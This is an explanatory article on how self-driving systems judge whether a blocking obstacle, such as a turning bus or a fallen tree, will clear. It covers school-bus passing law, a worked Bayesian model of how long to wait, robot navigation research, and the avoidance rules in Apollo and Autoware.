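# How Self-Driving Cars Judge Whether an Obstacle Will Move: Turning Buses, Fallen Trees and the Limits of Learned Scene Understanding

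## What must a driver know about an obstacle besides where it is?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. Waymo uses one to run driverless taxis in San Francisco, Phoenix and other American cities. Much of the system's work is finding the objects around the vehicle and keeping clear of them. But when an object blocks the road, the system needs more than the object's location to decide what to do.

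If a city bus is turning across the lane ahead, a car that stops and waits will have a clear road within seconds. A fallen tree across the same stretch of lane may fill the same space as the bus, and it may be no more still than a bus that has paused mid-turn to let someone cross. But the tree will stay there until someone removes it, so the driver has to go round it, turn back or ask for help.

A driver deciding whether to pass an obstacle must judge what it is, what anyone controlling it intends to do, how long it will stay, whether the law permits passing it, and which consideration should take priority when they conflict. Human drivers make these judgements so quickly that they can seem like a single act of seeing.

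An object's size and position can mislead a driver about what it is. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) describes a driverless vehicle that stops for an object that appears too large to drive over, which a person looking through the vehicle's cameras recognises as an empty bag.

Intent is what another road user is trying to do, which a driver can only infer from behaviour and surroundings. The bus's indicator, the angle of its front wheels and the lane it came from suggest it will finish its turn. A fallen tree has no intent, but the crew cutting it up does.

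A driver also needs to know an obstacle's temporal status, meaning whether it will clear by itself within seconds, within minutes, or not until someone removes it. The kind of object doesn't determine this. A bus in mid-turn is gone in seconds, while a bus with a broken axle stays until a tow truck comes. The driver distinguishes the two by context, which is everything outside the object that bears on its meaning, including signals, signs, cones, other traffic, the place, the time and what the driver saw a moment ago. For example, passengers standing on the pavement beside a bus with its hazard lights on considerably change the estimate of how long it will stay, even though the bus's shape and position are the same.

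A driver must also know whether passing the obstacle is legal. Every US state forbids a driver coming from behind to pass a stopped school bus while its red lights flash and its stop-arm is out, according to *Reducing the Illegal Passing of School Buses*, a guide from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. The law applies even though the bus is easy to recognise, will leave shortly and often leaves enough room for a car to get by. It protects children who may be crossing the road. The guide cites a Kansas survey that counted 1,267 deaths during loading and unloading over 53 years, with 73% of the victims aged nine or younger.

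A school bus's flashing yellow lights mean drivers must slow down and prepare to stop, and its red lights mean they must stop. *State Laws on School Bus Passing* (Wright, Smith and colleagues, 2024) traces how this duty grew. In 1934 a model traffic code asked drivers only to slow to 10 miles per hour. A later version required them to stop but then let them go, and today they must stay stopped until the bus turns off its red lights and folds in its arm. Some states exempt oncoming drivers on the far side of a divided highway, but states disagree about what counts as a division. In Texas a left-turn lane between the two directions does not, according to the statute reproduced in Public.Law's *Passing a School Bus; Offense*. A self-driving car there has to classify the strip in the middle of the road before it can tell whether it must stop for a bus on the other side. Waymo's taxis have handled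 school buses incorrectly on public roads.

By contrast, the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* lets a driver cross the centre of the road to get round an obstruction such as the tree, if this is necessary and the driver yields to oncoming vehicles. Software that treated every stationary object as an obstruction would therefore break the law when it passed the school bus in the same way as the tree.

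These considerations can conflict. The legal duty to stop for the school bus outweighs the free space beside it, and a police officer's hand signals can override a traffic light. Driving past an obstacle can also be a bad idea when no traffic rule forbids it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vehicle on fire where the lanes past it may be physically clear, but the right response is still to take another route or turn around.

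### Four responses and their costs

Whatever a driver concludes about the obstacle, only a few actions follow from it.

| Response | Suits | Cost when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | A bus finishing its turn | At a felled tree, the car stands indefinitely and becomes an obstacle to everyone behind it |
| Pass | A tree that leaves room on the other side | Beside a turning bus, a collision; beside a school bus, an injured child |
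| Take another route | A street blocked from kerb to kerb | A detour, and perhaps an awkward turn in the road, for a blockage that was about to clear |
| Ask for help | An object or scene that the software cannot interpret | Delay, and a drain on staff whom another vehicle may need more urgently |

A wrong decision to pass can injure someone within a second, whereas the harm from a wrong decision to wait builds up slowly. A cautious engineer would therefore make the car wait by default, but it can't wait forever, and how long it should wait has to be calculated separately.

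Passing and rerouting also belong to different levels of the driving task. SAE International's vocabulary classes overtaking as a tactical decision, which a driver makes in traffic, and the choice of route as a strategic one, which concerns the whole trip. Its definition of the "dynamic driving task", the part that an ADS must perform in full, excludes the strategic level, although SAE notes that taxi fleets may automate route planning too. If a fallen tree leaves no path for the software that steers within the street, a different part of the system has to choose a new route.

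Self-driving cars usually get help through remote assistance, in which remote staff answer the vehicle's questions or suggest a path without steering it directly. If a remote person steers or brakes, it is called remote driving. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones, where the vehicle may ask a person which lane the cones are meant to close. The vehicle keeps reassessing the scene while it waits, and the obstacle may be gone before the answer arrives.

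Remote assistants are few, and their help takes time. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026. The median one-way connection delay is roughly 150 milliseconds to centres in the United States and 250 to those abroad, so most of the wait presumably comes from the assistant, who must first understand the scene. The wait hardly matters when the obstacle is a felled tree, but it matters much more in an emergency. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) argues that a shooting exposed the limits of remote supervision when vehicles or the public need urgent intervention.

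### Following the bus through the software

Engineers have traditionally divided driving into perception, prediction and planning. Perception finds what is around the car, prediction forecasts how it will move, and planning chooses the car's own path. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classic arrangement as a sequence, with sensing and localisation before these tasks and control of the steering and brakes after them.

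Such a system would handle the turning bus roughly as follows. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) detect a large shape ahead, while the localisation software locates the car on a detailed map. Perception groups the measurements into one object, labels it "bus", draws a box around it and estimates its speed and heading. Prediction then generates possible paths for the next several seconds, in which the bus either completes its turn into the side street or stops partway for a pedestrian. Planning checks the car's options against those paths and selects an option that stops the car short of the bus, and control applies the brakes. The cycle repeats continually. After a few seconds the box no longer overlaps the lane, a path forward becomes available and the car moves off.

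Nothing in that sequence represents the bus as temporary. The car waits while the box is in its way and can proceed once the bus leaves. The same steps make the car stop for a fallen tree. Perception may lack a good label for a tree lying on its side, but even a perfect label would not change the forecast that it will stay where it is for the next several seconds. A bus stopped mid-turn can get the same forecast. Because the tree's box never moves, the planner never finds a path, and the car stays stopped unless its designers have added a way to tell a lasting blockage from a short one. This could be a timer, a written rule about cones and closed lanes, a map update, or a network that has learned what closed roads look like.

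SAE International's definition of "object and event detection and response" has a similar gap. It covers detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, preparing to respond, and responding appropriately. It does not mention how long an obstacle will stay, although the appropriate response to the fallen tree depends on that.

### Separate modules and end-to-end models

When a driving system is built from separate modules, engineers can test the perception module by itself, find the fault when it mistakes a bus for a truck, and replace the module without changing the rest. The weakness is in what the modules pass to one another. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that developers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that planners may work from simplified descriptions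 that omit information the sensors captured. If perception passes on only boxes, labels and speeds, the planner receives the passengers on the pavement beside a broken-down bus as a few more boxes, with nothing to connect them to the bus.

An end-to-end driving model is a single trained network that maps sensor data to a path or to controls. In its pure form, it has no fixed list of boxes between input and output. Developers train the whole network together, so an error in the final path adjusts every earlier stage, and any image detail that helps predict good driving can in principle influence the result. Tesla moved to this approach in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with one network.

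Modular and end-to-end systems are not sharply distinct. The perception and prediction modules in a modular system are often trained networks rather than written rules, and many systems called end-to-end still compute objects, maps and forecasts as intermediate steps. Guan and colleagues classify a system as end-to-end if its developers train and connect those steps for the sake of the final driving plan.

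Waymo's design falls between the two. One component quickly combines the sensor data into objects and their attributes, while a vision-language model, a network that takes in both images and text, interprets unusual scenes such as the burning vehicle. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes the quick component as splitting the scene into dozens of objects, while the vision-language model processes the scene as a whole. This difference matters for the bus and the tree because whether a road is closed usually depends on the whole scene rather than on any one object in it. Waymo's own account does not include how often the vision-language model interprets such scenes correctly.

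Waymo rejects pure end-to-end networks because, it says, it is hard to tell how they reach a decision. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes separate onboard software that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. This check could stop a car from pulling past a school bus, provided it recognises the bus's signals. It seems less suited to correcting the opposite mistake, in which a car keeps waiting behind a felled tree, because the stopped car is not about to hit anything.

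Learning from human drivers is a particular problem for permission, because people sometimes pass when the law forbids it. The NHTSA guide cites an estimate, based on a survey of bus drivers, of more than 43.5 million illegal school bus passes in the United States in the 2022–2023 school year. A network that copies recorded driving will copy some of that behaviour unless its developers filter the recordings or penalise the violation in later training. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe both remedies in general terms, with training first on a curated set of good driving and then on rare cases, with rewards for safe and lawful outcomes.

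### Rare situations and the vehicles that meet them

Felled trees are much rarer on the road than turning buses. They belong to what engineers call the long tail, the many kinds of driving situation that are each rare but together common. Waymo's dataset paper *WOD-E2E* (2025) presents 4,021 driving segments of kinds that occur less than 0.03% of the time. The long tail is a problem for both designs, because nobody can write a rule for every case and a trained network has few examples to learn from. Training on ordinary driving probably also biases a network toward waiting, since most of the blockages it sees there clear by themselves.

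A company can avoid some of these situations by restricting where its vehicles go. An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, times of day and speeds, in which the manufacturer designed it to work. The company can exclude snow or freeways, but not a tree that falls overnight on a street its taxis already serve. SAE International's example of remote assistance is a vehicle that encounters unannounced roadworks inside its domain.

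Driverless taxis provide the most direct evidence of how software handles such moments, because nobody on board corrects its mistakes. Evidence from supervised driver assistance, such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised), is harder to interpret. The car steers, brakes and chooses lanes, but a human driver must watch the road and take over when it hesitates or makes a mistake. If the car gets past a felled tree, the driver may have made the judgement. There is a similar but smaller doubt about driverless taxis, since a remote assistant may have told the car which way to go.

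## How long should a vehicle wait before going round?

A car stopped behind a blockage may be unable to classify it as temporary, like the turning bus, or lasting, like the felled tree. It can still decide sensibly if it estimates the probability, p, that the blockage will soon clear, and updates p as time passes. Every second without movement is weak evidence that the blockage is lasting, because a turning bus would often have left by then. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the size of each update.

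### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Blockages that clear by themselves last 10 seconds on average, and lasting ones average 1,800 seconds, or half an hour. Both durations follow an exponential distribution, so a blockage of a known kind has the same chance of ending in the next second however long it has already been there. The car incurs a penalty of 1 unit for each second it waits and C = 30 units for passing, which covers the effort and risk of driving round on the wrong side of the road.

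The chance per second that the road clears, h, is the average of the two kinds' rates, weighted by p:

h = p/10 + (1 − p)/1800

If the car waits one more second, it incurs a penalty of 1 unit but has probability h of avoiding the penalty C. Waiting is therefore worthwhile while h × C exceeds 1. With C = 30, this holds as long as p is above about 0.33.

If the car started with probability p₀ and has seen no movement for t seconds, Bayes' rule gives

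p = p₀e^(−t/10) / [p₀e^(−t/10) + (1 − p₀)e^(−t/1800)]

The term e^(−t/10) is the chance that a clearing blockage would still be there after t seconds. It shrinks quickly, while the matching term for a lasting blockage hardly changes, so p falls.

| Seconds stopped | p, starting from 0.9 | h × C | p, starting from 0.999 | h × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.70 | 0.999 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 2.31 | 0.997 | 2.99 |
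| 20 | 0.55 | 1.66 | 0.993 | 2.98 |
| 30 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 2.94 |
| 60 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 2.16 |
| 80 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.79 |

A car that starts with p at 0.9 should wait about 29 seconds and then pass. After 30 seconds, the probability that the obstacle is the lasting kind has risen from 0.1 to about 0.69. A car that saw the bus begin its turn might start with p at 0.999, and should then wait about 77 seconds. If the car has recognised a fallen tree, p is 0 and h × C is just 0.017, so it should wait only for oncoming traffic to pass.

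The rule is based only on the chance that the obstacle will clear in the next instant, so it can choose a detour too early. Suppose a train will clear a level crossing in exactly 20 seconds. Until then the chance of clearing in the next instant is zero, so the rule would send the car on a 30-unit detour to avoid a 20-unit wait. The bus and the tree don't cause this problem, because h only falls as the car waits. Once another second of waiting isn't worthwhile, no later second will be either.

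Ross (1969), in *Infinitesimal Look-Ahead Stopping Rules*, proved the general result that looking one instant ahead is optimal if a process can never leave the states where the rule is to stop once it has entered them. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter, covers the version with discrete time steps, which is closer to how a car's planner works. The argument still holds with a third kind of blockage, such as a delivery van that leaves within minutes, because h falls for any mixture of kinds that each have a constant rate.

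### Why the average wait misleads

A simpler method would compare the average wait with C, the penalty for passing. At p = 0.9, the average wait is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1800 = 189 seconds. This is over six times C, so the vehicle would pass at once.

That is wrong because the car doesn't have to wait until the road clears. Lasting blockages contribute 180 of the 189 seconds, and the car can stop waiting long before they end. The expected penalty for a limited wait is the average time spent waiting plus C times the probability that the road is still blocked at the cutoff. With a cutoff of 29 seconds, the road clears in time in about 85% of cases, and the expected penalty is about 15.8 units, roughly half the penalty for passing at once.

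The exact cutoff has a fairly mild effect. The average penalty is 19.6 units if the vehicle gives up after 10 seconds and 17.8 if it gives up after 60, both far below 30 units. Raising C, the penalty for passing, tenfold to 300 only doubles the wait to 58 seconds.

The starting probability matters more. Some driving software uses a fixed timer, which has one starting probability built in. If engineers set the timer to 29 seconds for the ambiguous case, the car wastes 29 seconds at every recognised tree. At the turning bus, it stops waiting when the probability that the bus will soon finish is still 0.98, and pulls out beside a vehicle that is about to move.

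### When the sensors can be wrong

The example assumes that the car always sees correctly whether the blockage is still there. Rosen, Mason and Leonard (2016) dropped that assumption in *Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Mapping in Semi-Static Environments*. Their "persistence filter" keeps a robot's map up to date by computing the probability that each feature on it, such as a chair, is still in place. The filter needs a prior distribution for how long such features last, and the rates at which the detector misses features that are there and reports ones that aren't. Between observations, the probability decays along the survival curve, and each new observation moves it up or down according to how reliable the detector is.

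On a road, this would stop a car from driving forward as soon as one camera frame shows no tree. Suppose the probability that the tree is still there starts at 95% and both error rates are 20%. One empty frame lowers the probability to 83%, a second to 54% and a third to 23%. But this arithmetic assumes that the errors are independent. A network that has hardly ever seen a trunk lying across a street may miss it in every frame, and the filter would then give a high probability that the road is clear while the tree is still there.

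Rosen and colleagues call h the hazard rate and suggest designing the prior by choosing how h changes over time. In one of their examples, the hazard rate starts high and then drops sharply, so anything still present after the drop is probably static, like a wall. Mixing buses and trees produces a similar but smoother drop.

A single constant rate produces no such drop. Canh, Zhang and Chong (2026), in *Which Objects Stay?*, point out that such a model is memoryless, so an object's survival does not change the estimate of how much longer it will stay. A car using one would predict the same remaining wait after five minutes as after five seconds. The 2016 paper solves this by treating the rate as unknown, with possible values ranging over several orders of magnitude. Each second of survival then makes the slow rates more likely.

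Rosen and colleagues simulated single map features, not traffic, and found that the filter decided when to delete a feature from the map more accurately than a method that relied only on the latest detection. The simpler method's estimates were closer to the truth in some runs where the detector made few errors or the robot seldom returned.

*Perpetua* (2025), a later extension, lists three limits of the original filter, and all three matter at a blocked road. The filter holds only one hypothesis about how a feature behaves, but the car needs at least two. It treats a feature that has vanished as gone for good, but a second bus may follow the first into the turn. It also takes the prior as given, so somebody has to supply it.

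### Choosing a route when blockages may clear

A persistence filter estimates whether something is still there, but it does not choose an action. Researchers often model that choice as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the true state of the world is hidden. The planner keeps a probability for each possible state, updates it after every observation, and scores each action partly on what it would reveal.

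Marthi (2010), in *Navigation in Partially Observed Dynamic Roadmaps*, applied this to a robot in a building whose short route runs through a blocked hallway. If the planner gives obstacles no hidden type, the robot either leaves immediately or waits forever, because nothing it sees while waiting can change its estimate. Marthi's model has three hidden types: temporary obstacles, people and static objects. The sensors detect that the way is blocked but can't identify what is blocking it. The robot waits for a while, then takes the long way as the static type becomes more probable. Marthi (2012), in *Robust Navigation Execution by Planning in Belief Space*, tested the planner on a physical robot. The planner produced the timeouts that programmers would normally write by hand.

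Marthi also describes a mistake a robot can make after deciding to leave. As the robot drives the long way round, the blockage behind it becomes increasingly likely to have cleared. A planner that simply lowers the penalty for the blocked route over time may turn the robot round halfway, and a taxi could make the same mistake.

Older research started from maps rather than obstacles. In the Canadian Traveller Problem, a traveller discovers that a road is blocked only on reaching it. The basic version treats every blockage as permanent, like a fallen tree. *Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of the Canadian Traveler Problem* (2017) describes a "recoverable" variant in which blocked roads reopen after a recovery time, so the traveller can wait or take another route.

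*OSCAR* (Sahak, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a robot can perform when it assumes every blockage is permanent. In the simulation, people, chairs, bins and tubes blocked an indoor robot's routes for varying lengths of time. A planner that removed every blocked route from its map for the rest of the trip reached the goal within an hour on only 13.1% of trips, because it ran out of routes.

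Their own method, OSCAR, learns a survival curve for each class of obstacle from experience. At a blockage it picks the longest time W that it is prepared to wait, by minimising the expected time to the goal:

J(W) = ∫₀ᵂ A_clear(c) dF(c) + S(W) × A_avoid(W)

A_clear(c) is the total time to the goal if the obstacle clears after c seconds, and A_avoid(W) is the total time if the robot waits W seconds and then goes another way. F(c) is the probability that the obstacle has cleared by c seconds, and S(W) is the probability that it has not cleared by W seconds. The bus-and-tree example is the special case where A_clear(c) = c and A_avoid(W) = W + 30.

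OSCAR took 160.7 seconds per trip on average, compared with 159.3 for a version that was given the true survival curves. Always waiting took 218.2 seconds, and always rerouting took 264.7. A written rule to wait for people and reroute for everything else took 210.5 seconds, only slightly better than always waiting.

A robot that learns from experience how long blockages last needs to include the ones it abandons. If it leaves after 60 seconds, it records only that the obstacle lasted longer than that. In a test where the true average remaining time was 246 seconds, OSCAR estimated 241 seconds when it used these incomplete records and 206 when it discarded them. A taxi fleet that learned only from the blockages its cars waited out would underestimate long-lasting ones in the same way.

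OSCAR's main weakness is that it overestimates how long rerouting will take, because it assumes the robot will wait out any further blockage on the new route. *SPARROW* (Sahak, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) corrects this with a planner that also simulates later encounters. The planner treats identifying the obstacle as a separate action that takes 5 seconds. Until the robot takes that action, it infers the obstacle's class from how long the blockage has lasted, using the same form of Bayes' rule as the car. In a test on a physical robot, blockages by people cleared after 40 seconds on average and blockages by chairs after 313. Trips averaged 144.8 seconds with SPARROW and 182.3 with OSCAR.

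Looking at an obstacle to identify it helped more when clearing times varied more between types of obstacle. Removing the option to look lengthened trips by 57% on a simulated grid where those times differed by minutes, but made no measurable difference in a simulated atrium where they were closer together. Clearing times differ far more between a bus and a tree than between a person and a chair, so telling a bus from a tree should help a good deal.

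These results don't transfer directly to the road. Both planners count only time, and their robots stop short of any obstacle and choose another corridor. A car that crosses the centre line may hit someone, so its C has to include that risk, along with any legal restrictions on passing. C is effectively infinite for passing a school bus with its red lights flashing, so the calculation can only compare waiting with taking another route.

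Planners built for traffic usually plan less far ahead. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) models driving as a POMDP in which other road users' intentions are hidden. The car chooses among nine 2-second manoeuvres over an 8-second horizon. That is long enough to decide whether to slow down for the bus, but too short to compare a 29-second wait with a detour. Such a planner could still apply the one-instant rule if another part of the system supplied p and C.

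*Planning Control in Response to a Driving Obstruction* (Jiang, Tao and colleagues, 2018), a Baidu patent application, describes a system that compares the estimated time and risk of passing an obstruction with those of taking a detour. The system also tracks what other vehicles do. In the worked example, suppose drivers ahead are three times as likely to go round a lasting blockage as one that will clear. Seeing one of them go round would lower p, the probability that the blockage will clear, from 0.9 to 0.75 and shorten the wait from 29 seconds to 18. The application contains no test results, so it doesn't show how well the system works.

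### Asking for help as a fourth action

The same calculation can include asking remote staff for help, as an action with a penalty, a delay and an error rate. *HARPS* (2021), a framework for robots that consult a person, models the helper as a sensor with a fixed probability of answering and a fixed probability that an answer is right.

With the invented numbers from before, an instant and perfect answer would let the car wait for every bus and pass every tree immediately. From p = 0.9, the expected loss would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12 units instead of 15.8, so the answer is worth at most 3.8 units. If it takes 20 seconds to arrive, it is worth only about 1.9. If the car doesn't ask until p = 0.33, when it is about to give up waiting, then asking and waiting 20 seconds for a reply has an expected loss of about 36.5 units, compared with 30 for simply passing. Slow help is most useful when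 the car requests it early and keeps watching the road while it waits.

Remote staff make mistakes, so the car should treat their answer as strong evidence rather than fact. Suppose the car has waited 20 seconds, p has fallen to 0.55, and a helper who is right 95% of the time replies that the blockage will clear. This raises p to 0.96 and justifies about 39 more seconds of waiting. If the helper is wrong, the car loses those seconds but still stops waiting eventually. It is more dangerous for the helper to say wrongly that the blockage won't clear, because that sends the car round a bus that is about to move.

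Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, calculated a similar threshold for simulated robot arms that had failed at a task. A correct repair cost 1 unit, a wrong one cost an extra 10, and asking a person cost 3. The simulated person answered correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% and wrongly 5%. With these costs, the robot should ask when its own diagnosis is less than about 59% likely to be right. If a question cost 1 unit, the threshold would rise to 82%, and if it cost 10, the robot should never ask.

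The six vision-language models that Pathak and Krishna tested did not behave like this. The models did not change how often they asked when the cost of a question changed fourfold, and their stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated costs. A driving system probably needs the same precaution, although they did not test one. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) instead trains a policy to request help only when help is likely to be useful, taking into account whether the robot's progress has stalled and how expert the operator is.

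### Where the starting probability comes from

The calculation depends on p, the probability that the obstacle will move, which the car must set before it starts waiting. In the example, every tenfold increase in the starting odds adds about 23 seconds to the wait. If the software sets p to exactly 1 because it has recognised a bus, Bayes' rule can never lower it, and the car will wait behind a broken-down bus until somebody intervenes. If it sets p to exactly 0 for a tree, p will stay at 0 even while a crew is lifting the trunk out of the road.

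A label alone gives a poor starting value, since a bus in mid-turn and a bus with a broken axle are both labelled "bus". Canh and colleagues use past observations instead of labels for household objects, looking up how long similar-looking objects stayed put. Their method predicted persistence better than the standard persistence filter in 116 of 120 simulated sequences. But it compares objects by appearance and size, so it would probably match both buses to the same past examples.

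*PreSIST* (Adkins, Ravisankar and Biswas, 2026) also estimates persistence from an object's surroundings, contrasting a car at a traffic light with one in a parking spot. One version of the system asks a vision-language model to describe the scene and the object, then estimate how long the object will remain. Its middle range of estimates was 0.4 to 20 seconds for a car in a driving lane and 1 to 6 hours for a parked car. A method that looked up a typical duration for the class "car" gave 1 to 8 hours for both. A self-driving taxi that started from that value would treat a car waiting at a light as parked and try to go round it.

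The version that uses the language model takes about 8 seconds per object, nearly as long as the average temporary blockage in the worked example. A faster network trained to imitate it takes 0.04 seconds, but it estimated 2 to 16 minutes for the car in the driving lane. Both versions were least accurate on footage from single hour-long sessions. They correctly judged whether an object would still be there 71% and 77% of the time, where chance is 50%. Adkins and colleagues suspect the cause is subtle differences over short periods, which a car behind a stopped bus also has to judge.

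## How do written rules tell a brief blockage from a lasting one?

Many driving systems use conditions written by engineers rather than calculating the probability that a blockage will clear. These conditions cover things such as how long a vehicle has stood still and how far it is from the next traffic light, and the car goes round an obstacle only if the obstacle meets them. In the waiting calculation, this is equivalent to setting p close to 0 for obstacles that meet the conditions and close to 1 for the rest.

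Engineers were writing rules like these by 2007, when the US defence research agency DARPA held its Urban Challenge. Driverless cars had to obey California traffic law among other vehicles on a closed air base, so they had to work out which rule applied to each scene. They had to wait their turn behind a car at a stop line, but find another route if a barrier blocked the road.

Programmers can write such logic as a table of states and events. ROS, a collection of open-source robot software, hosts navigation code in this form. Each cell gives the action to take when a certain event occurs in a certain state, and the state that follows. For example, a "Collision" event in the "Block" state triggers an evasive action. Until a programmer fills in a cell, it produces an error and leaves the car in its current state.

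### When Apollo borrows the oncoming lane

Apollo is open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. To stop the car, its planner places a virtual wall across the road ahead. *SafePlanner* (2026), which tested the planner for faults, reports that Apollo uses the same kind of wall for obstacles, traffic lights and stop signs. The wall therefore does not indicate how long the car should wait, and other code has to decide whether to go round an obstacle.

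That code first checks whether the lane is blocked. *Path Bounds Decider*, a developer's blog post (IcathianRain, 2021), describes how the code sweeps forward along the lane, narrowing the free space wherever an obstacle's edge intrudes. If the left and right limits meet, the lane is blocked at that point. The sweep covers only static obstacles, which in that version meant anything slower than 0.5 metres per second.

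If a second lane runs the same way, Apollo can change lanes. If there is only one, it must consider "borrowing" a neighbouring lane, which may carry oncoming traffic. Another developer's notes, *apollo决策规划学习* ("Learning Apollo's decision-making and planning"), list six conditions for this:

- The car has only one lane it could follow.
- It is travelling below a set maximum speed.
- The obstacle is far enough from a junction.
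- The obstacle has blocked the lane for long enough to count as long-term.
- The obstacle is in an acceptable position relative to the destination.
- The car can pass the obstacle at the side.

Apollo measures "long-term" in frames, which are cycles of the planner. In a reply on the project's GitHub page, one of the developers gives 10 frames, or one second, as an example setting. One second of waiting provides very little evidence. In the invented example from the waiting calculation, it would lower p only from 0.9 to 0.89.

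The timer therefore can't tell a brief blockage from a lasting one by itself, so Apollo has a separate function that judges whether the obstacle is movable. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), a security study of driving software, explains that this function reserves lane borrowing for things that will not move, such as a box in the road. If the vehicle ahead is part of a traffic queue, the car should stay where it is, because pulling into the oncoming lane would make the congestion worse.

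The junction condition suits the turning bus, since buses usually turn at junctions, but it also applies to a tree that has fallen near a corner. *SafePlanner* found that Apollo forbids lane changes and lane borrowing near intersections, and some of the failures the paper recorded were permanent stops. One of these stops began when a lane change failed and Apollo started rerouting, which erased its planning history. Apollo then reclassified the scene by comparing the positions of the car's front end and a stop sign, but the planner couldn't handle the virtual wall in this situation.

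Apollo's documentation describes a fallback in which a car that has stood still for an extended period reroutes and leaves the roadway. *SafePlanner* has a category for failures in which an intended behaviour like this is missing from the code rather than implemented incorrectly. A car behind a fallen tree depends on this kind of fallback more than on any of the six conditions.

### Autoware's thresholds

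Autoware is another open-source driving system. Autoware Foundation's *Avoidance module for static objects* documents the rules for going round stopped objects in unusual detail, with a default value for every threshold. These are the main defaults for vehicles, as of September 2025:

| What the module measures | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Above 1 m/s for more than 1 second | The vehicle counts as moving, so the car never goes round it |
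| Time stopped | 3 seconds | The car doesn't go round before then |
| Offset from the lane's centre | 1 metre | A vehicle closer to the centre doesn't count as parked |
| Distance to a traffic light ahead | 100 metres | If a vehicle closer than this doesn't look parked, the car waits |
| Distance to a crosswalk | 30 metres | As for the traffic light |
| Angle to the lane | 20 degrees | Beyond this, the vehicle may be merging or leaving the lane |

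A car shouldn't go round a vehicle waiting at a light, because that vehicle will soon move. According to the page, Autoware's perception can't tell which vehicles are waiting, so the developers judge by position instead. Drivers usually pull over to the side to park and stay in the middle of the lane when waiting.

A vehicle can pull over to the edge of its lane and still fail the one-metre offset test. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a van 2 metres wide with its side on the lane's edge has its centre only 0.75 metres from the lane's centre. To pass, it has to stick out over the edge by 25 centimetres. A further test divides the vehicle's offset by the room it had to pull over, and requires a result above 0.8.

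The module classes a stopped vehicle as "ambiguous" if it doesn't clearly count as parked or waiting. Engineers can set the module to ignore ambiguous vehicles, to go round them automatically, or to prepare a path and wait for an operator's approval. If an ambiguous vehicle seems to be merging or leaving the lane, the module waits to act until the self-driving car is within 10 metres of it.

### Four obstacles under Autoware's rules

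The rules handle a normally turning bus correctly. While the bus is moving, the speed rule excludes it. If it pauses for a pedestrian, the timer runs out after 3 seconds, but the car still waits because the module never goes round a vehicle that is at a steep angle and covers most of the lane. A bus that breaks down in mid-turn has the same position and angle, so the car waits behind it indefinitely.

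A delivery van with two wheels on the kerb is also easy to classify, since it is far enough from the lane's centre to count as parked. The self-driving car must leave a gap of at least 0.7 metres when passing it, in case someone opens a door, compared with 0.2 metres for a car that isn't parked. But if the driver leaves the van squarely in the lane, it is unclear whether the van is parked.

The clearest failure is the broken-down car. According to the Autoware Foundation's page, the logic can't avoid a vehicle that has broken down in the centre of the lane. Within 100 metres of a traffic light, the self-driving car will wait behind it whatever the setting for ambiguous vehicles. If the lights are less than 100 metres apart, this applies to the whole street. Farther from a light, an operator can approve a path around the vehicle. An engineer could instead choose the automatic setting, but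 then the self-driving car would also go round drivers who have stopped in the lane for a moment to let someone out.

There is no object class for trees, so perception would probably label the tree "unknown". By default, the module plans a path around unknown objects, and most of the conditions about lights, junctions and time stopped apply only to vehicles. If the trunk leaves a gap, the car should find it fairly quickly, using the oncoming lane if necessary. If the trunk reaches from kerb to kerb, the module does nothing and other software has to stop the car. ROS Index's *autoware_motion_velocity_obstacle_stop_module* describes a component that plans this kind of stop, with a separate distance setting for unknown objects.

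So the rules handle a tree better than a broken-down car only because perception doesn't recognise the tree. Failing to recognise a paused bus could be dangerous. If perception labelled the bus "unknown", perhaps because its side filled the camera's view, the vehicle rules would no longer apply and the car could try to go round it.

Autoware might not be able to correct that mistake. It checks for other traffic before it starts to go round an obstacle, and it can give way at that stage. Once the car has begun to move across, the module cannot respond to an approaching vehicle. According to the page, this would need a new module or an operator's intervention.

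### Cues beyond position

Developers have tried to use better evidence than position to judge what a stopped vehicle is doing. In *Detecting blocking objects*, a patent belonging to the driverless taxi company Zoox, Ghafarianzadeh and Sapp (2021) argue that simple rules are often inaccurate. For example, a rule that treats every stationary vehicle at a green light as blocking the road would misjudge one in a long line of cars waiting to turn. A vehicle at a red light may also be stopped because it has broken down.

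The patented system uses two trained models in sequence. The first finds an object, classifies it as a vehicle and determines that it is stationary. The second takes measurements of the vehicle and its surroundings and outputs the probability that the vehicle is blocking the road. The planner uses this probability to decide whether to pass or wait.

Many of the measurements would help to tell a broken-down bus from one in mid-turn. They include the state of its lights and doors, its angle to the road, whether a person is standing nearby, the state of the traffic signal and the distance to the next junction. The system can also record whether other vehicles have gone round it and whether its speed is unusual for the surrounding traffic. Because a bus or truck hides the road in front of it, the measurements also include faint sensor readings that suggest another object is hidden there. If that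 object is a car, the bus is probably waiting in a queue.

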